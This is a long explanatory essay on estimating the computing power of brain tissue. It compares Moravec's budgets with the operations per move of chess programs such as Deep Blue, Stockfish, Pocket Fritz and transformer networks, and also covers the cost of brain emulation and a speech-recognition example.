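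In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) studied what players see when they look at a board. They gave three players, from novice to master, two tasks. In one, the player copied a position that stayed in view. In the other, which de Groot had devised, the player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. When a player placed several pieces without glancing back at the board in the first task, or without a long pause in the second, Chase and Simon took those pieces to be a single pattern in the player's memory.

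Psychologists call such a pattern a chunk. A strong player knows more chunks, so more of any position is familiar, which would explain why strong players remember positions better. Gobet's *Chunks* describes how Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated the number of chunks a master knows by simulating players' memory on a computer and extrapolating to a master's performance. Their estimate was about 50,000, which the psychologist Dennis Holding thought was too many. On the chunk theory, familiar patterns also bring suitable moves to mind, so the player has only a few candidates to examine.

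This narrow search is slow. The psychologist Neil Charness estimated in 1981 that moderately skilled players generate about four moves of analysis per minute. But Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players complex positions and found that the stronger ones searched faster, looked further ahead and considered more positions. The figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times as high as in earlier studies. When the same researchers gave players at most 10 seconds for a move, however, the results fitted theories based on pattern recognition. They concluded that players switch between recognition and search to suit the task.

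Connors, Burns and Campitelli directly repeated de Groot's study in *Expertise in complex decision making*, and their results support both findings. They asked 22 players, including six grandmasters and five international masters, to think aloud about two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, and all of them searched much faster than players in earlier studies, but the results still agreed with de Groot's overall conclusions. Players who think aloud may leave out positions they reject too quickly to mention, so rates measured this way are probably too low.

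### Operations per position

The number of operations a person spends on each position can't exceed the computing power of the whole brain multiplied by the time available. At Moravec's 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, a player who examines four positions a minute for three minutes uses at most

10^14 × 180 ÷ 12 = 1.5 × 10^15 instructions per position.

The table also includes a player who searches ten times as fast. That rate is an illustration, because Campitelli and Gobet did not compare their players with Charness's.

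| Who is searching | Positions in three minutes | Instructions per position | Instructions per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player, four positions a minute | 12 | at most 1.5 × 10^15 | at most 1.8 × 10^16 |
| Player, 40 positions a minute | 120 | at most 1.5 × 10^14 | at most 1.8 × 10^16 |
| Deep Blue, Hsu's figure | 40 billion | 16,000 to 40,000 | 6.4 × 10^14 to 1.6 × 10^15 |
| Deep Blue, average in the match | 23 billion | 16,000 to 40,000 | 3.6 × 10^14 to 9.1 × 10^14 |

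The slower player's limit per position is about 40 to 90 billion times Deep Blue's figure, but its limit per move is only 11 to 50 times as high. Using the retina's measured size lowers both limits by a factor of about 12, which makes the limit per move about equal to the highest figure for Deep Blue.

The enormous difference per position mostly reflects how few positions a person looks at. Dividing by 12 assigns each position a twelfth of everything the brain does, including hearing and keeping the body upright. Besides evaluating positions, the player also has to imagine the pieces on new squares, remember which lines are finished and decide what to look at next, which a computer does in a few instructions.

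Nor does the limit show that recognizing patterns must take a lot of computation. Suppose a program stores 50,000 patterns of five pieces each and spends two instructions on checking each piece. It can compare a position with all of them in

50,000 × 5 × 2 = 500,000 instructions.

That is 12 to 31 times what Deep Blue needed for a position, but only a three-billionth of the slower player's limit. Such a program would find only exact matches, and its patterns might not suggest good moves. If people match positions inexactly, as Cozzie believes, imitating them would take more computation. Still, the number of patterns a master knows does not by itself require computing power close to a brain's.

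### The same result, the same choices or the same internal activity

Moravec's comparison of the retina with robot vision is fairly close because both take in an image and detect edges and movement. By his count, the retina makes 10 million detections a second, so a program that replaces it has to make 1.8 billion in three minutes. In the same time, a chess player chooses one move from about 32. A chess program has to match far less of what the brain tissue does, and it can choose different moves as long as it wins as often.

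One can ask a program to match a player in three different ways:

- **The same result.** The program scores as well as the player against the same opponents, with the same time per move.
- **The same choices.** The program plays the moves that the player would play, including the mistakes.
- **The same internal activity.** The program reproduces what the player's neurons do on the way to the move.

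Deep Blue's programmers aimed only to match the results of human play, so they were free to use any method. A machine that never chose the same move as Kasparov could still have beaten him. Early chess programmers had tried to copy how people think. According to Hsu, Chess 4.5 was the first program to show, in the late 1970s, that an engineering approach relying on speed might work better.

Matching a player's choices is more demanding, because many positions have several good moves and the program has to pick the one this player would pick. It also has to predict when the player would overlook something, and a fast, accurate search doesn't help with that. Programmers have since trained neural networks to predict human moves, but such a network can still work quite differently from a brain.

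A program that reproduces a brain region's internal activity is an emulation, which *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines as a model that aims to match a brain's components and internal, causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Carlsmith points out that it is hard to specify how brain-like a program must be without making an arbitrary choice.

An emulation that is accurate enough and runs at the brain's speed will also make the player's choices, and a program that makes the player's choices will also get the player's results. The least possible costs must therefore come in this order:

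same result ≤ same choices ≤ same internal activity.

This does not show how large the gaps are. It also applies only to the program of each kind that needs the least computing power, and a programmer may write one that needs far more.

The retina gives some idea of how large the gaps in computation could be. Network models of ganglion cells come closer to matching the retina's output than Moravec's edge detectors do, but they need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation, some of which is probably wasted.

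### What it costs to imitate a computer chip

Computer chips are a good test of how much an estimate based on emulation can overstate the computing power a task needs, because engineers know exactly what chips compute. Carlsmith's estimate for the V100 chip, based on its transistor count, was 200,000 times too high. He adds that someone who didn't know how the chip processes information would have no obvious way to correct it.

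His other example is a real simulation of the 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s with a clock that ticked about a million times a second. Programmers simulated it transistor by transistor on a computer whose clock ticked about a billion times a second. The simulated chip ran at about 1,000 ticks a second, a thousand times slower than the original, so the computer needed about a million of its own ticks to reproduce each tick of the 6502.

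Imagine that the old chip is running a chess program that takes one minute, or 60 million ticks, to choose a move. There are at least three ways to replace it:

- Simulating the transistors takes 60,000 seconds, or nearly 17 hours, for the same move.
- Translating the program to run directly on the new computer takes 0.06 seconds, if one new tick does the work of one old tick. The choices are still identical.
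- Writing a better program that plays at the same strength might take even less time, but the moves would sometimes be different.

Someone who measured only the transistor simulation would overestimate by a factor of a million the compute this program needs to play chess. The translation avoids nearly all of the simulation's computation because a programmer knows that the chip carries out instructions and that nothing else about the transistors affects the move.

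Neuroscientists don't have such a description of the brain. Carlsmith cites a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502. They could observe and change anything in the chip and found interesting structure in the data, but the methods did not reveal how the chip's processing is organized. If these methods can't reveal which details of a simple chip matter, a simulation of brain tissue is likely to include many unnecessary details.

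The chips do not show that every estimate based on neurons is too high. Carlsmith notes that other ways of emulating a chip may be more efficient, and that no part of a computer corresponds neatly to a neuron. Engineers also design chips so that programmers can ignore the physics of the transistors, but brains did not evolve under that requirement. The brain may rely on chemical or electrical processes that happen easily in tissue but take a lot of computation to reproduce on a digital computer.

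### What it costs to simulate neurons

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer called LineShine. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. The computer sustained 24.44 petaflops, or about 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is 240 times Moravec's figure for the whole brain and about 2,800 times the figure based on the retina's measured size.

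This is how fast the computer worked. It would be the speed needed to run the model in real time only if the simulation had kept up with real time, which Feng and colleagues do not claim. The simulation used only about 1% of the processors' combined peak speed of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so arithmetic was not the main difficulty. Delivering signals between neurons takes little calculation, but the computer has to fetch data from scattered places in memory and send huge numbers of very short messages. The model also needed at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, each with 576 gigabytes of memory. A budget in FLOP/s therefore greatly understates the hardware that an emulation needs.

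More detailed neurons cost far more. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex by Kuriyama and colleagues, with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran at an estimated 7.31 petaflops. Dividing each computer's speed by its number of neurons gives

CerebroSim: 2.444 × 10^16 ÷ 8.6 × 10^10 ≈ 280,000 FLOP/s per neuron

mouse cortex: 7.31 × 10^15 ÷ 9 × 10^6 ≈ 810 million FLOP/s per neuron.

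The difference is nearly 3,000-fold, although part of it may come from how fast each simulation ran compared with real time. Moravec estimated that an efficient program needs only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron in the brain.

These figures allow a rough estimate for a chess player. Fifty cubic centimetres of tissue outside the cerebellum contain about 640 million neurons, and Moravec's rate gives a tissue budget of 3.3 million MIPS. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, simulating those neurons would require the following computing power.

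| Method | Operations per second | Compared with tissue budget |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's tissue budget | 3.3 × 10^12 | 1 |
| Simple neurons, at CerebroSim's rate | 1.8 × 10^14 | about 55 times |
| Detailed neurons, at the mouse simulation's rate | 5.2 × 10^17 | about 155,000 times |

Deep Blue used about as much computing power as the first row lists, going by Moravec's figure of 3 million MIPS. Simulating the neurons of one small part of Kasparov's brain in detail could therefore take more than 100,000 times the computing power that Deep Blue used to beat him.

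The simulation would not necessarily play chess either. Feng and colleagues built their model to reproduce the activity of a resting brain, with and without epilepsy. They set the connections between regions from brain scans, but drew the strengths of individual synapses at random and kept them fixed. What a chess player has learned presumably depends on particular connections, which this method does not copy. A computer can therefore use hundreds of times Moravec's figure to simulate a brain without gaining any of its skills.

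The same problem arises with the much smaller nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith wrote in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. With so few neurons to simulate, computing power was hardly the main obstacle. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a later project, BAAIWorm, which connects a detailed model of the worm's sensory and motor circuit to a simulated body and surroundings.

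The same review argues that even with faster computers, researchers still need simpler models that describe whole groups of neurons instead of following every signal. But a simpler model doesn't always take much less computation. Simulating a small network of simple neurons can take nearly as much as running an elaborate model of a whole group.

Researchers can't yet say how much detail an accurate emulation needs. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* repeats a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for a human brain, from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The supercomputer El Capitan runs at more than 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, over a thousand times the low figure. Reaching the high figure would take more than 600 billion such machines. Carlsmith mentions an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, where most people expected the necessary level of detail to require between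 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, though the workshop probably attracted people with particular views. These figures exclude the work of fitting a model to a particular brain.

### When a program needs more than the tissue

A chess program can also need more computation than the brain tissue that does the same job. Deep Blue may be an example. If Kasparov used less than one-thirtieth of his brain for chess, then at Moravec's rate Deep Blue had more computing power than the tissue he used.

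A cruder program makes the point more clearly. Hsu says that alpha-beta pruning made Deep Blue's search up to 40 billion times faster. Without it, a program that searched equally deep could have had to examine

40 billion × 40 billion = 1.6 × 10^21 positions per move.

At 16,000 instructions per position and three minutes per move, a minimax search without pruning takes about 1.4 × 10^17 MIPS, or 1.4 billion times Moravec's figure for Kasparov's whole brain. The program would not play any better, because alpha-beta pruning finds a move of the same value when it searches to the same depth.

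This program is a wasteful way to play chess, so it doesn't show that Kasparov's brain must have more than 10^17 MIPS. But someone who knew about minimax but not alpha-beta pruning might think that chess at Kasparov's level required that much.

### Which inferences are valid

If an emulation of a player's brain reproduces the player's moves at normal speed, the computing power it uses is enough for chess at that strength. The most efficient chess program therefore needs no more than that. How much less it could need is unknown, but chess on the 6502 shows that the difference can be a factor of a million. This upper limit doesn't hold if the emulation leaves out something the player needs, as a model with random synapses does.

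A chess program supports fewer conclusions about the brain. If it runs on 1,000 MIPS and plays as well as a grandmaster, 1,000 MIPS is enough to play at that level. The grandmaster's brain tissue may still do a great deal more, and emulating it may take a supercomputer. If the program needs a billion MIPS, the tissue may achieve the same play with much less computing, because the programmer may have missed a better method.

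The tissue budget, which isn't derived from an emulation or a chess program, only estimates how much computing power is enough. A program that plays as well with less therefore doesn't contradict it. A program that needs more doesn't contradict it either, unless someone can show that no better program is possible.

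## Comparing the chess budget with programs of known strength

Since Deep Blue, programmers have reached roughly grandmaster strength by several methods, some of which need thousands or even millions of times as much computation per move as others. To compare these programs with a tissue budget, one has to match playing strength and thinking time, then count the operations per move, excluding computation used in training.

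### Matching strength and thinking time

A chess program's rating depends on the opponents it has played. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that plays chess without search. In blitz, games of a few minutes each, the network earned a rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess and 2299 against other programs. If two players in one pool had those ratings, the stronger would score 97% against the weaker. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions that a program would play on, players in the two pools rarely face each other, and programs may punish the network's occasional blunders more severely.

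Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind. They note that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow pace of tournament chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one such network won 5–0, but against a single player rated a little over 2100.

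Playing strength has to be measured with games rather than puzzles. When Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of their network on puzzles alone, it made the largest gains on tactical tests but lost roughly 260 rating points. The opponents also have to be fairly close in strength. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a LessWrong writer called hippke matched Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against the modern program Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so it is clearly much stronger, but the size of the gap can't be calculated from that score.

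Extra thinking time helps people and search programs, but a network without search takes a twentieth of a second to choose a move and would choose the same one with more time. A blitz rating can therefore be compared only with the computing a person's brain does in blitz, at about five seconds a move. For a long game, three minutes a move is a fair allowance.

A chess program can also use memory in place of computation, by looking up some moves it would otherwise have to calculate. Tables that list the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces take up 140 terabytes, and hippke estimates that they add about 50 rating points.

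### Search programs on small computers

The best evidence from games against people comes from a phone. In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 played in the Mercosur Cup in Buenos Aires and scored 9.5 points out of 10, including a win over a grandmaster rated 2522. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) gives its performance as 2938. According to HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*, from the maker of the program's chess engine, it ran on an HTC phone with a 528-megahertz processor. If it thought for three minutes on every move and completed one instruction per clock tick, it executed

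528 million × 180 seconds = 9.5 × 10^10 instructions per move.

The phone's 528 MIPS is less than 1% of the tissue budget for one cubic centimetre of brain.

A performance rating based on a nearly perfect score is unreliable. The rating of 2938 implies opponents with an average rating of about 2430, and scoring half a point less would have lowered it to about 2810. Still, a program that scores 9.5 out of 10 against such opponents is almost certainly of grandmaster strength.

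Experiments with Stockfish suggest that much less computing power is enough. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8 could examine and had it play 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and older programs. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating, which hippke took as 2850, at about 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a home computer from 1994. A computer running at that speed executes 1.2 × 10^10 instructions in three minutes.

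A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke measured strength against positions per move instead.

| Positions per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 136,500 | 2977 |
| 68,300 | 2802 |
| 34,100 | 2716 |
| 17,100 | 2439 |

The same post lists how fast Stockfish 8 runs on old processors, so one can work out the clock ticks per position. A 500-megahertz Pentium III examines 127,000 positions per second, or one every 3,900 ticks. A 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 examines 6,200, or one every 12,100 ticks. To play at 2716, Stockfish then needs

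34,100 × 3,900 to 12,100 = 1.3 × 10^8 to 4.1 × 10^8 ticks per move.

The older Pentium would need five and a half seconds for that. If one tick counts as one instruction, this method gives a budget for play near Kasparov's level that is 15 to 45 times lower than the 2020 estimate. hippke thinks measuring positions per second directly is probably better than converting through MIPS, so the lower figures deserve more weight. Still, the gap between the estimates shows how rough such counts are.

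None of these slowed-down versions played against people. hippke took the 3302 from a list that rates programs against one another and found the other ratings by having Stockfish play itself. Self-play exaggerates rating differences, so the slow versions may be stronger than the table suggests. For example, Stockfish 13 was 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3 in the developers' own tests, but only 379 points ahead on a list with many other programs. Errors in the ratings have a limited effect on the budget because Stockfish improves steeply at low speeds. Going from 17,100 to 136,500 positions raises its rating by 538 points, so even an error of that size would change the budget only about eightfold.

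Better software reduces the budget even when the method stays the same. hippke found that Stockfish 3 (2013) needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13 (2021) to play equally well in fast games.

### The cost of a move for a network without search

Ruoss and colleagues built a transformer, a type of network common in language models. It divides its input into small units called tokens and applies the same parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to every token. The input is a chess position and one legal move, and the output is an estimate of the chance of winning after that move. The program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate, without calculating the opponent's replies.

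For each token, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so

operations per move = 2 × parameters × tokens × legal moves.

The largest network has 270 million parameters and 79 tokens, 77 of which describe the position. Ruoss and colleagues give the number of legal moves as roughly 30, and their training data supports this, with 15.3 billion moves from 530 million positions, or 29 per position. The result is

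2 × 270 million × 79 × 30 ≈ 1.3 × 10^12 operations per move.

The formula assumes that all the parameters act on every token. That assumption is sound, because the network's published dimensions imply about 16.8 million parameters in the main matrices of each of its 16 layers, or 268 million in total. The formula leaves out the step in which tokens exchange information, but that adds only about 1%.

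In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) list 427 billion operations for the same program. That number equals 270 million × 79 × 20, so they evidently counted a multiplication and its addition as one operation and assumed 20 legal moves instead of 30. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but their results differ threefold.

The next table gives the tissue budgets for the same thinking times, at Moravec's 67,000 MIPS per cubic centimetre.

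| Tissue used | Operations in 5 seconds | Operations in 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cubic centimetre | 3.3 × 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^13 |
| 50 cubic centimetres | 1.7 × 10^13 | 6.0 × 10^14 |
| 300 cubic centimetres | 1.0 × 10^14 | 3.6 × 10^15 |

In blitz, the network uses about four times the budget for one cubic centimetre, a thirteenth of the budget for 50 and less than one-seventieth of the budget for 300. Over three minutes, it would use a tenth of the smallest budget, but that comparison isn't fair because the extra time would improve only its human opponents' play.

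Based on the retina's measured size, 50 cubic centimetres of tissue can perform 1.4 × 10^12 operations in five seconds, almost exactly what the network needs. Someone who knew of no other program might take this match as strong confirmation of the retina-based estimate.

The hardware also has to be fast enough. On one of Google's specialized AI chips, the network takes an average of 57 milliseconds to choose a move, or about 2.2 × 10^13 operations per second. That is slightly more than the tissue budget for 300 cubic centimetres, though the chip has to sustain that rate for only a fraction of a second. At one operation per clock tick, the phone that ran Pocket Fritz would take 40 minutes to choose the same move.

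The count leaves out some help from Stockfish. The network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning, because it rated many moves as equally good. When its five best moves all had an estimated winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among them. The rating of 2895 therefore includes this occasional help.

### Cheaper networks of similar strength

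Later networks no longer matched the tissue budget. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that uses one token for each of the 64 squares. It also has a mechanism for representing the board's geometry, so it can learn, for example, that two distant squares on the same diagonal are close for a bishop. One version, Leela-CF, has 191 million parameters and can choose a move in a single evaluation instead of running once for each legal move.

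Leela-CF reached a rating of 2374 in a tournament where Monroe and colleagues fixed the older transformer's rating at 2299. They list 7.6 billion operations per move for Leela-CF, or about 1.5 × 10^10 if multiplications and additions count separately. The older transformer needs about 84 times as many. If an estimate based on 50 cubic centimetres of tissue had matched the older transformer's budget exactly, it would have been about 84 times too high for Leela-CF.

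Weaker networks differ just as much in operations per move. Monroe and Chalmers trained a network with 6 million parameters that used 214 million operations per move, by their way of counting, and scored 2105. The smallest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained used 14.2 billion, 66 times as many, and scored 2007.

Search can also make better use of the same amount of computation. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, has a much smaller network of 27.6 million parameters. Monroe and Chalmers list 1.77 billion operations for one evaluation, so a search of 400 positions takes

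400 × 1.77 billion × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^12 operations.

That is about as many as the 270-million-parameter transformer needs, but AlphaZero scored 2470 to the transformer's 2299 in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. They warn against reading too much into such comparisons, partly because AlphaZero, unlike their network, receives the game's earlier moves as input.

The difference between playing with and without search is also less sharp than it sounds. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that some of these networks have learned to look ahead internally, so a single evaluation may include something like a small search that the operation count would not show.

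### Networks that predict human moves

Some programmers want a network to choose the move a person would choose, including mistakes. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues began this work in 2020 with Maia, a set of networks that each imitated players in one rating range. Its latest successor, Maia-3, is a Chessformer with 79 million parameters. Monroe and colleagues tested it on positions from Lichess blitz games, where it predicted the player's move 57.1% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia.

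With 64 tokens and one evaluation per move, Maia-3 needs at most

2 × 79 million × 64 ≈ 1.0 × 10^10 operations.

The network takes both players' ratings as part of its input, so it can imitate a beginner or a master with the same number of operations. The compute budget for imitating a player therefore need not rise with that player's strength.

This doesn't show that 10^10 operations are enough to make the same choices as a particular player. Maia-3 still predicts the wrong move in 43% of positions. Some of those errors are unavoidable, because two people with the same rating often choose different moves, and one person may choose differently on different days. Making the network 16 times larger, starting from a version with 5 million parameters, only raised its accuracy from 55.4% to 57.1%. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that the accuracy of Allie, an earlier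 network with 355 million parameters, was limited more by the number of available human games than by the network's size.

Predicting moves well doesn't guarantee playing at the right strength. In *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, Marcus (2026) compared Maia-3 with a newer Allie that has 5.6 billion parameters and with Marcus's own network, Chessbook-1, which has 199 million. On Marcus's scale of 0 to 100, the new Allie scored 99 for predicting moves and Maia-3 scored 85. For matching a player's strength, the new Allie scored 48, Maia-3 scored 56 and Chessbook-1 scored 81. Marcus chose the tests and had an interest in the result, but errors in a few critical positions could plausibly change a program's strength without much effect on its average accuracy.

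### General language models

Language models trained on general text can play chess, but usually badly for the amount of computation they use. An early exception was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which earned a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess by continuing a game's written record. Monroe and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters. At that size, it would use 3.5 × 10^11 operations per token, or about 10^12 for a move written in three tokens. That is close to the budget of the 270-million-parameter transformer, which was rated more than 500 points higher in the same pool.

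Models that reason in words before answering did worse in several tests. *LLM CHESS* (2025) evaluated more than 50 models and gave OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, a rating of only 758. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in over 800 games. None could beat a version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1100, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. o3 did win a 2025 exhibition between language models, which Chessdom reports played from text alone, without tools. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words. Language models have improved quickly since then, so the newest ones may play much better.

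OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but an invented example shows how large such a budget can be. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 10,000 tokens before moving needs

2 × 100 billion × 10,000 = 2 × 10^15 operations per move.

That is more than Deep Blue used against Kasparov. With access to tools, the same model could run Stockfish and play far better using a tiny fraction of that computation.

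Queen, a recent model from Princeton University, combines a language model with a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. According to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), it chooses a move and explains it in ordinary language. It has 4 billion parameters, and Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives its rating as 2697. The Leela network alone is rated 2987. Without that network, the language model lost all 32 of its games and is rated 514, though that rating is only rough because it scored no points. The language model makes Queen more useful to a student, but it adds computation and weakens its play.

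### Training compute

A low program budget may depend on a great deal of earlier computation. Training a transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each token, compared with two when the network is in use. Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs for 10 million steps, with 4,096 examples in each step:

6 × 270 million × 79 × 4,096 × 10 million ≈ 5.2 × 10^21 operations.

The trained network could choose about 4 billion moves with the same amount of computation. Stockfish also had to estimate the value of every move in the training data, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor.

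Generating games by self-play takes far more computation than training on them. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network on 500 million games that an earlier network had played against itself, with about 200 positions per game and 600 positions searched for each move. If every searched position needed a new evaluation by a network of 100 million parameters, producing the games took about 8 × 10^23 operations. By a similar estimate, the training run that followed took about 10^21 operations.

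A person also has to learn the game. If a player studies for 10,000 hours using 50 cubic centimetres of brain, that tissue performs 1.2 × 10^20 operations at Moravec's rate, about a fortieth of the computation used to train the 270-million-parameter transformer. With training included, the network would seem to need much more computation than the player, although it uses only a thirteenth of the same tissue's budget to choose a move in blitz.

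Programs with hand-written rules also need computation during development. Monroe and colleagues note that the Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year.

### The spread between programs

The table lists programs of roughly grandmaster strength. It counts an instruction, a clock tick and a floating-point operation as equal. The figures for Pocket Fritz and Deep Blue, and the MIPS-based figure for Stockfish, assume three minutes a move. The ratings come from different pools.

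| Program | Method | Evidence of strength | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8, from positions per move | Search | 2716, estimated from self-play | 1.3 × 10^8 to 4.1 × 10^8 |
| Stockfish 8, from MIPS | Search | 2850, estimated from self-play and older programs | 1.2 × 10^10 |
| Leela-CF | One network evaluation | 2374 against programs | 1.5 × 10^10 |
| Pocket Fritz 4 | Search | 2938 in ten games against people | up to 9.5 × 10^10 |
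| Transformer with 270 million parameters | One evaluation per legal move | 2895 in blitz against people, 2299 against programs | 1.3 × 10^12 |
| AlphaZero, 400 positions | Network and search | 2470 against programs | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Deep Blue | Search on special chips | Beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 | 3.6 × 10^14 to 1.6 × 10^15 |

The highest figure is about 12 million times the lowest. Some of that spread comes from uncertain conversions, but even with the higher figure for Stockfish, Deep Blue used at least 30,000 times as many operations to play at about the same level. Without Deep Blue, the figures still differ by a factor of up to about 11,000.

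For 10 to 300 cubic centimetres of tissue and either retina size, the budget for a three-minute move is 10^13 to 3.6 × 10^15 operations. Only Deep Blue falls in that range. The budget for a five-second move is 2.9 × 10^11 to 10^14 operations, a range that includes the large transformer and AlphaZero but not Leela-CF. Stockfish at 2716 is below this range by a factor of at least 700.

A better brain estimate can't fix this, because chess has no single program budget for it to predict. Dividing the tissue budget by a thousand would bring it closer to Pocket Fritz but further from Deep Blue. The tissue estimate gives one figure for a given player, while the computation a program needs depends on its search method, its evaluation function and how well its programmers wrote it.

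Moravec rated things by the smallest computer that could mimic their behaviour, so one might compare the chess budget only with the program that needs the least computing power. Nobody knows how much that program would need. The lowest figure in the table is only the lowest that anyone has measured, and the 32-fold improvement between two versions of Stockfish suggests that it could fall quickly. So far the tissue budget is also a poor estimate of the minimum, since the phone had less than 1% of the budget for a single cubic centimetre of tissue.

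### Whether low budgets confirm Moravec's view

Moravec could welcome these results. He sees chess as an easy task for machines, and a phone that beats grandmasters fits that view better than a room-sized computer does. He could attribute the low compute budgets to people using their brains inefficiently.

The comparison with Deep Blue implied that Kasparov used his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. If Stockfish can play at his level on 68 MIPS, the same calculation gives one part in 1.5 million. The difference comes from better ways to search and evaluate positions, not from anything about Kasparov's brain, so the supposed efficiency mostly measures the quality of chess software at the time.

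Moravec's view therefore supports the prediction that machines would master chess before they could see and move as well as people do, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much computing power chess would take. The phone in Buenos Aires had about one six-thousandth of the speed budgeted for 50 cubic centimetres, 3.3 million MIPS. If computers double in speed every twelve to eighteen months, as Moravec estimated, a forecaster who used that budget to predict when a handheld computer would play as well as Pocket Fritz would have predicted a date 13 to 19 years too late.

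The same budget worked much better as an estimate of how much computing power is enough. A computer with 3.3 million MIPS could have run every program in the table at its listed strength within three minutes a move, except perhaps Deep Blue, which would have needed about 9 million MIPS by the highest figure in the table. With the best software, though, a machine thousands of times slower would have been enough.

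## The same method applied to speech, hearing and vision

Chess is a hard case for a compute budget based on neural tissue, because players use tissue that also does other work and because evolution did not select for playing chess well. Carlsmith doubts that the neural resources people use for noughts and crosses, checkers, chess and Go have any simple relation to the computing power that programs need to match human play. He thinks identifying objects is a better test of what the brain can compute, since people have always needed to recognize predators and food.

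Seeing and hearing also involve far more data than a chess position does. On the website Edge, Moravec wrote that people process megabytes of sounds and images per second, and that speech and vision programs evaluate thousands or millions of hypotheses to find the meaning in small samples of such data. Anatomists know roughly which parts of the brain do most of this processing, so the share of the brain used for seeing or hearing should be easier to estimate than the share used for chess.

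### Working back from a speech program to the brain

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler used such tasks to ask whether a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s has more computing power than a brain. Nvidia introduced a machine of about that speed in 2017, at $150,000. Moravec had started from a piece of tissue and looked for programs that did similar work. Drexler started from a program and asked what fraction of the brain's activity a person would need for the same job:

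whole-brain estimate = program's computing power ÷ fraction of the brain's activity.

The fraction covers only activity that could contribute to the task at that moment, which excludes forming long-term memories. Drexler estimated it from volumes of cortex, so in practice it is close to the task's share by volume.

One of his examples is Deep Speech 2, which the Chinese company Baidu built in 2015 to transcribe spoken English and Mandarin. Drexler describes its accuracy as close to a person's or better, and says it needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with one speaker. He supposed that the cortex relevant to hearing and understanding speech makes up at least 1% of the brain, and that transcription needs the equivalent of a tenth of that cortex. The fraction is then one thousandth, and

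10^9 ÷ 10^-3 = 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

This is a hundredth of Moravec's figure. Someone who had used Moravec's figure to set a budget for speech recognition would have done the calculation in the other direction:

10^14 × 10^-3 = 10^11 instructions per second, or 100,000 MIPS.

That budget is 100 times what Deep Speech 2 uses, if one instruction counts as one FLOP. Using the retina's measured size lowers the budget to about 8,600 MIPS, which is still nearly nine times what Deep Speech 2 uses.

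In Drexler's calculation, the program's speed comes from a real system, but the fraction of the brain used for the task is a guess, and different guesses give very different answers. If transcription needed all of a region that fills 1% of the brain, the budget at Moravec's rate would be 1,000 times what the program uses. For the budget to match the program, transcription would have to use one part in 100,000 of the brain. That is 15 cubic millimetres, or a cube about 2.5 millimetres wide, which seems far too small.

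It is also hard to say which tissue does the same job as the program. Deep Speech 2 turns sound into text, but a listener also notices who is speaking, in what mood and from which direction, and usually understands what they mean. Drexler's fraction is supposed to exclude all this, but nobody can identify the tissue that only transcribes. He acknowledges that no neural system does exactly the same task as a machine, so every such comparison is approximate.

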